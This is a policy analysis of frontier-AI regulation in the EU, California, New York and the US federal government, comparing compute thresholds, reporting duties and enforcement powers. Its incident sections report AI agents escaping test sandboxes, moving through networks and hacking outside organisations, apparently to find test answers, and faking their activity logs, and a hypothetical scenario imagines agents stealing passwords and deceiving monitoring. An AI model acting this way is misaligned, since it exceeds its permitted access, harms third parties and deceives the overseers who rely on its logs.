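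The paperwork consists of technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation, unless their models are among the largest.

### Where the safety duties begin

The safety duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Nobody can apply that description with confidence to a model still in training, so the lawmakers added a threshold for training compute. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

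The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about as much text, and its estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations fall below the threshold.

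The European training-compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and about half the usual outside estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the Act covered the best models already on sale.

Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to a European Commission list of frequently asked questions. The Commission can change the threshold too. These provisions partly answer the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for danger, though a company could release a small but dangerous model before the Commission designates it.

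### What the largest developers must do

A company whose model crosses the line has five main duties:

- It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the model's development, release or use.
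- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against cyberattacks.

The last four are in Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The duty to notify can start well before release, because a company plans its computing budget in advance. According to the Act's preamble, in a copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, early notice is especially useful for open-source models because the rules may be harder to apply after release.

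Karnofsky advised Magma to do most of this voluntarily. The main difference is that companies must now tell an official about it. Under the Act, a company does not need permission to release a model, and it evaluates the model itself. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the European market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Act does not promise that the government will also test them.

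### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains the vague terms "state-of-the-art" evaluation and "adequate" security. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and Yoshua Bengio helped to lead the work on safety. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

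Under that chapter, a company writes a framework that defines risk levels and states which ones it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It assesses the model during development and before release, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. By release, it gives the AI Office a report with its reasoning and test results.

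The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A company has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

These are much more specific than the Seoul promises, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object to a framework that is obviously too lax, but it would find it harder to object to one that relies on optimistic risk estimates, because there is no agreed way to measure, for example, the probability of losing control of a model.

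About two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, because only a formal European standard can do that. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

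### When the rules apply

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The AI Office also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Commission still says it prefers these talks and would use its formal powers where they are not enough.

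In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Citing delays in technical standards and in member states' preparations, the law postponed the rules for high-risk uses but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| What applies | Original date | Date after the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
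| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What the Commission can do to a company

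The Commission can demand documents, information and access to the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. This is far more access than voluntary testers in Britain had usually received.

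Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

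Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage.

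The power to issue interim orders is the closest European law comes to an emergency brake, and a company might challenge it. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation itself, under an article of the Act that tasks it with setting procedures for fines. Article 93 mentions restrictions and recalls but not interim orders, so a court would have to decide whether the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not grant.

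The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, compared with about 100 people at the British institute. Virkkunen expected extra European capacity for testing models, especially in cybersecurity, to be ready only by 2027.

### The first test of the new powers

Within weeks, the Commission used its powers to ask selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name them. Virkkunen said it had skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

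Two incidents that summer gave the questions some urgency. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

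Talks did not settle the matter, and on 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

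Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies to their requests (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted any model under these rules.

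### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence because both escapes happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the companies may have broken other laws, such as those on hacking, but not the AI Act.

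The people who spoke to Bloomberg replied that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act partly supports this. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin while a model is still in training. Both provisions would have little effect if the law did not cover anything before release.

Another reply, which looks weak, is that Article 2(8) itself withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions" (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent that attacks Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agent to leave the laboratory.

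The exemption ended once a model was on the market, so it did not cover a company's testing of a model that it already sold in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can also count as being on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own engineering work might meet that description.

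The exemption is strongest for a model that left the laboratory only by accident. Even then, the Commission may be able to act without punishing the test. If the company later sells the model or a close successor in Europe, officials can treat it like any other product on the market and ask whether the company took the escape seriously in its risk assessment and fixed the containment.

The timing also makes it harder for the Commission to fine the companies for the escapes. Both companies disclosed the incidents before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, although the duties already applied. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a fine for them would be open to legal challenge. A fine for a misleading answer to a request sent after August would be easier to defend. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading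 the Commission or blocking an evaluation is punishable in its own right.

### How far Brussels reaches into California

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its offices are. A Californian company that plans to sell in Europe has to do several things before release: notify the Commission, decide how to secure the model, run evaluations and have its documents ready. Doing this separately for European customers would make little sense, since the company trains one model for everyone.

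The Act gives the Commission much less power over a company that keeps its best model private. The Next Web reported that the Commission spent months asking for access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public, before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. The British institute had access by April, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Commission could not compel access until August. Still, a company could train a similar model today, use it only in California and argue that it had never placed the model on the European market. California has since adopted its own disclosure rules, but the EU cannot enforce them.

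This matters for the 2022 plans because Magma's hardest decisions come while it has a powerful model it does not yet trust. It could spend its 6 to 24 months on private testing without any European official ordering it to stop or hurry. The Commission would probably know about the model if Magma meant to sell it in Europe, and could later keep it off the European market. But the Commission could not easily stop Magma from using the model internally, where a misaligned system might already do damage.

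A company can also delay its European launch, though it would lose some sales. The United States government may take the company's side. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, and the Commission would have to expect a similar reaction if it withdrew a leading American model from the EU market.

### The European grades in December 2026

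Testing before release is the hardest measure to grade. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models, but self-testing does not count for this measure. The Code calls for outside evaluators, but companies can decline to sign it. The Commission can compel access to a model for its own evaluation, but the research exemption makes it unclear whether it can do so before release. The grade is therefore "by consent", and a court ruling against the exemption could raise it.

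| Measure | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | By compulsion | Notification above 10²⁵ FLOP, incident reports, and formal requests for information |
| Testing before release | By consent | Outside evaluators under the voluntary Code of Practice |
| Legal duties on developers | By compulsion | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reporting and security |
| Power to stop a model | By compulsion, on the European market only | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines; not yet used, and no clear power over training |
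| Direction of research or development | None | The Act sets conditions on models and does not choose what companies build |

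## California: from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

The European Commission has little power over a model that a Californian company uses only at home. California's government is better placed because the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to its governor, Gavin Newsom (2024). State senator Scott Wiener has taken two bills on frontier models through the legislature. The first, SB 1047, would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle such risks. Newsom signed it a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

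### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The compute threshold was in the same range as the one in Biden's executive order, which had no cost test. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could have reset the compute thresholds from 2027.

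Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown had to cover the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

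Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if the model acted with little human oversight and a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

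From 2026, SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year and a senior officer to sign an annual statement to the attorney general.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, rather than making them automatically liable for a disaster. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how its precautions compared with its competitors'. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and sought damages or a court order. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

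The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance, but not to license models.

### The argument over the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They called its concerns "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in 2026.

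Supporters could point out that the companies had already promised much of what the bill required. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes Wiener calling it a "commonsense measure" to codify those commitments. In Seoul that May, the leading developers had pledged not to deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. If any company did not mean this, that was a good reason to make the pledge law. Companies that did mean it would have lost little, especially since the bill let each company design its own tests.

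Opponents' best argument was that nobody knew how to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. There were no agreed tests, so a developer would have learned whether it had been careful enough only when a court ruled. Companies that publish their model weights, such as Meta, had a harder problem, because their duty of care would have extended to versions that others had modified with modest amounts of computing power, and no test before release can anticipate everything others will do. The danger also still looked distant. A few weeks after the veto, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it failed every hacking task meant for experienced professionals.

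In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's method. It selected models by size and cost, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anybody used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

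Newsom's complaint about size is hard to take at face value, because SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties. It leaves small, dangerous models as unregulated as SB 1047 would have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, refused to believe that Newsom had found the bill too narrow, and the later law supports him. Newsom's demand for evidence was more consistent with what he did next.

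### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with the motto "trust but verify". Companies would choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and governments would check the disclosures. These might include the results of a company's own red-teaming, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The group also suggested a registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines.

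Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to cover disclosure by the largest developers, drawing on the experts' recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The expanded bill left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its mandatory audits, and its shutdown requirement.

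Late amendments weakened the bill further, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press article (Winshell, 2025), attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

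### What SB 53 requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The threshold is ten times the European one, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the European threshold but not California's.

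Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

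- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model could be catastrophic, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this.
- **Transparency report.** Any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by the day of release. A large developer adds summaries of its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part.
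- **Internal use.** A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- **Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
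- **Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised SB 53's whistleblower section for leaving most people out. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53's new protection does not cover an engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents, though the law preserves the right under California's general labour code to report violations.

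### One release and one accident under both bills

Suppose that Magma, the company from Karnofsky's scenarios, earns $2 billion a year and spends $200 million training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It releases the model in March. In May, some copies of the model that Magma's own engineers are using as agents break out of their isolated computers, steal passwords from a supplier and cause $3 million of damage. Nobody is hurt. An inquiry finds that Magma had skipped some of the containment measures it had promised.

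| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Magma gives the attorney general a protocol and prepares a shutdown | Magma's published framework applies, with no separate filing for this model |
| Release | Magma must hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable, and a court can order it to | Magma publishes its risk summaries and decides for itself |
| After release | Magma sends a signed statement within 30 days and hires an auditor every year | Magma sends summaries of risks from internal use |
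| Accident | Magma reports it within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Magma probably has nothing to report |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages and court orders | Up to $1 million for each breach of the framework |

The accident fits two of the kinds of reportable incident listed in SB 1047, because the model did something no user had requested and technical controls failed critically. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Magma would not have to report the break-in alone, but it would have to report the accident if the agents had deceived its monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

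In practice, SB 1047 was weaker on the release itself than the table suggests. Magma would have run the tests, and no state laboratory would have examined the model. The company's first signed statement could have reached the attorney general 30 days after customers got the model. To stop the release in advance, officials would have needed a warning from an employee or an obvious gap in the protocol. Once they had evidence, though, they could have gone to court under a law written for the purpose.

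### The first real accident

An incident involving OpenAI's models tested SB 53 in the law's first summer. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters of several models to measure how well they could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access except through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

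Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED and Mission Local added that the law excludes incidents during safety evaluations, but the exclusion covers only deception by a model, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was about hacking, and METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the deception if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The exclusion alone does not settle whether a report was required, but Snow's conclusion is defensible because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

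Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting duty, provided that the models were above the compute and cost thresholds and that officials could show an increased risk of critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the escape. Its ban on risky use exempted "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI would have argued that measuring a model's hacking skills qualified. The state would have had to show that the test was unreasonable or that OpenAI's security had violated the bill's other requirements. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna preferred federal regulation.

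OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Reports and enforcement in 2026

The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark is not evidence of violations. Anyone can read a published framework, but legislators have little to check it against, because the internal-use summaries go to a state office that must restrict access to them.

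The state learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). Bonta opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, then sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

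The lawsuit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and seeks to end a public nuisance. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and to make each of two defendants pay $2,500 per violation, as well as any profits from the violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court may count violations differently, but an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than fines of this size. SB 53 itself lets the attorney general seek only fines from developers.

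OpenAI says it has since introduced more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

Another company, xAI, sued in December 2025 to block a different Californian law's requirement to disclose training data, which it called an unconstitutional attack on trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The same argument would be harder to make against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under it.

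### Does SB 53 only write existing practice into law?

Wiener's office said in 2025 that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and according to the law's preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks. A company can meet the transparency requirement with a system card, the document that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already published with new models. So the claim that SB 53 codifies existing practice is mostly right for the framework and the release report.

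Even there, the legal duty adds a possible penalty. A company that promises to test for biological risks and then skips the tests now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. Developers that disclosed less than their competitors must now disclose more. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are more clearly new, since companies did not routinely send either to a state government.

The law holds a developer to its current framework but lets it weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

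The law also provides no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Events in 2026 support the argument about enforcement, at least for accidents during testing. Officials learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and about dozens of other incidents because Bonta investigated.

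Defenders reply that SB 53 is narrow on purpose. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets legislators base later rules on demonstrated risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stronger rules. Karnofsky similarly advises governments to learn first and regulate later. But a law meant to gather evidence should at least collect reports of serious accidents, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede that California still has to ensure that enough information about them reaches the government. Lowering the reporting threshold would help with fairly little burden, since a report doesn't commit the company or the state to anything further.

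### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly narrowed, in less time. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final act keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It applies from January 2027.

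Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's campaign against state AI laws.

### California's grades in December 2026

SB 53 is rated "none" for testing before release, while the European Union was rated "by consent". The European Code of Practice calls on companies to use outside evaluators, but SB 53 only requires them to disclose whether they did. Newsom signed legislation on independent audits in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026), though those audits cover a company's procedures and don't test its models.

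The rating for the power to stop a model is also "none", because Bonta's lawsuit relies on general laws and no court has granted the orders he wants. Under SB 1047, it would have been "by compulsion". SB 53 would require Magma to tell California more than it told anyone in 2022, but Magma would still decide how to test its model, how long to wait and when to release it.

| Measure | Grade | Basis |
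|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | By compulsion | Internal-use summaries, incident reports and published risk assessments, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Testing before release | None | Developers disclose the role of outside evaluators but need not use any |
| Legal duties on developers | By compulsion | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers |
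| Power to stop a model | None | SB 53 provides only for fines against developers; the suit against OpenAI is pending |
| Direction of research or development | None | The state does not choose what companies investigate or build |

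## The United States federal reversal of 2025

While California was writing SB 53, the federal government was withdrawing its own rules. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump ended the only federal reporting requirement for frontier developers. By December he had told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But government scientists kept testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes before release, so the federal government had not fully returned to its minimal role of 2022.

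### The reporting duty ends in January

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including ones on vaccination rules for federal workers and West Bank sanctions. The document gives no reason specific to AI.

Trump explained the reversal three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order describes some existing policies as barriers to innovation and sets a new goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also calls for AI systems free of ideological bias. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind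 whatever conflicted with the new goal, and offer exemptions until those changes were complete.

The reversal ended frontier developers' duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to hand over red-team results. Trump could end this duty in a day because the Commerce Department had never finalized the regulation proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). An agency normally needs a new round of public notice and comment to repeal a final rule.

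The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make the duty binding, stayed in force. The US AI Safety Institute also survived. It belonged to NIST, and its testing agreements depended on the companies' consent, not on the order.

The reporting duty ended just as training runs were starting to reach the size it covered. Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at several times 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order would have required xAI to report a run of that size. xAI had no announced testing agreement with the US government until May 2026, so after the revocation it could decide how much to tell federal officials.

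Trump's officials also dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped chip exports to most countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was the first rule to restrict exports of model weights above a compute threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Older chip controls remained, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted, and the department issued guidance to strengthen them.

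### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments on 11 February, at the Paris summit that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

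Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and could kill a new industry. He credited the American lead to an open regulatory environment, and expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. He cited European data protection law as a warning, saying it burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and led some to block European users. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

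Vance's argument about established companies is reasonable against rules that cover every firm. It is much weaker against the duty Trump had just revoked, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost on the order of $100 million, and the startups and graduate students he promised to protect were not going to start one.

The speech changed no law, and Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Britain did not sign either. That same month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but the testing continued, as it did in the United States.

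### The safety institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao, who writes on AI policy at Harvard, called this language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao (2025)). The complaint was also odd because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

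Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained part of NIST. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

CAISI's foreign duties were a larger change. It was to examine AI systems from rival countries for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and to assess the state of international competition. It also had to help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This could put government testers in an awkward position with their European counterparts, whose rules they were now supposed to resist.

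Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

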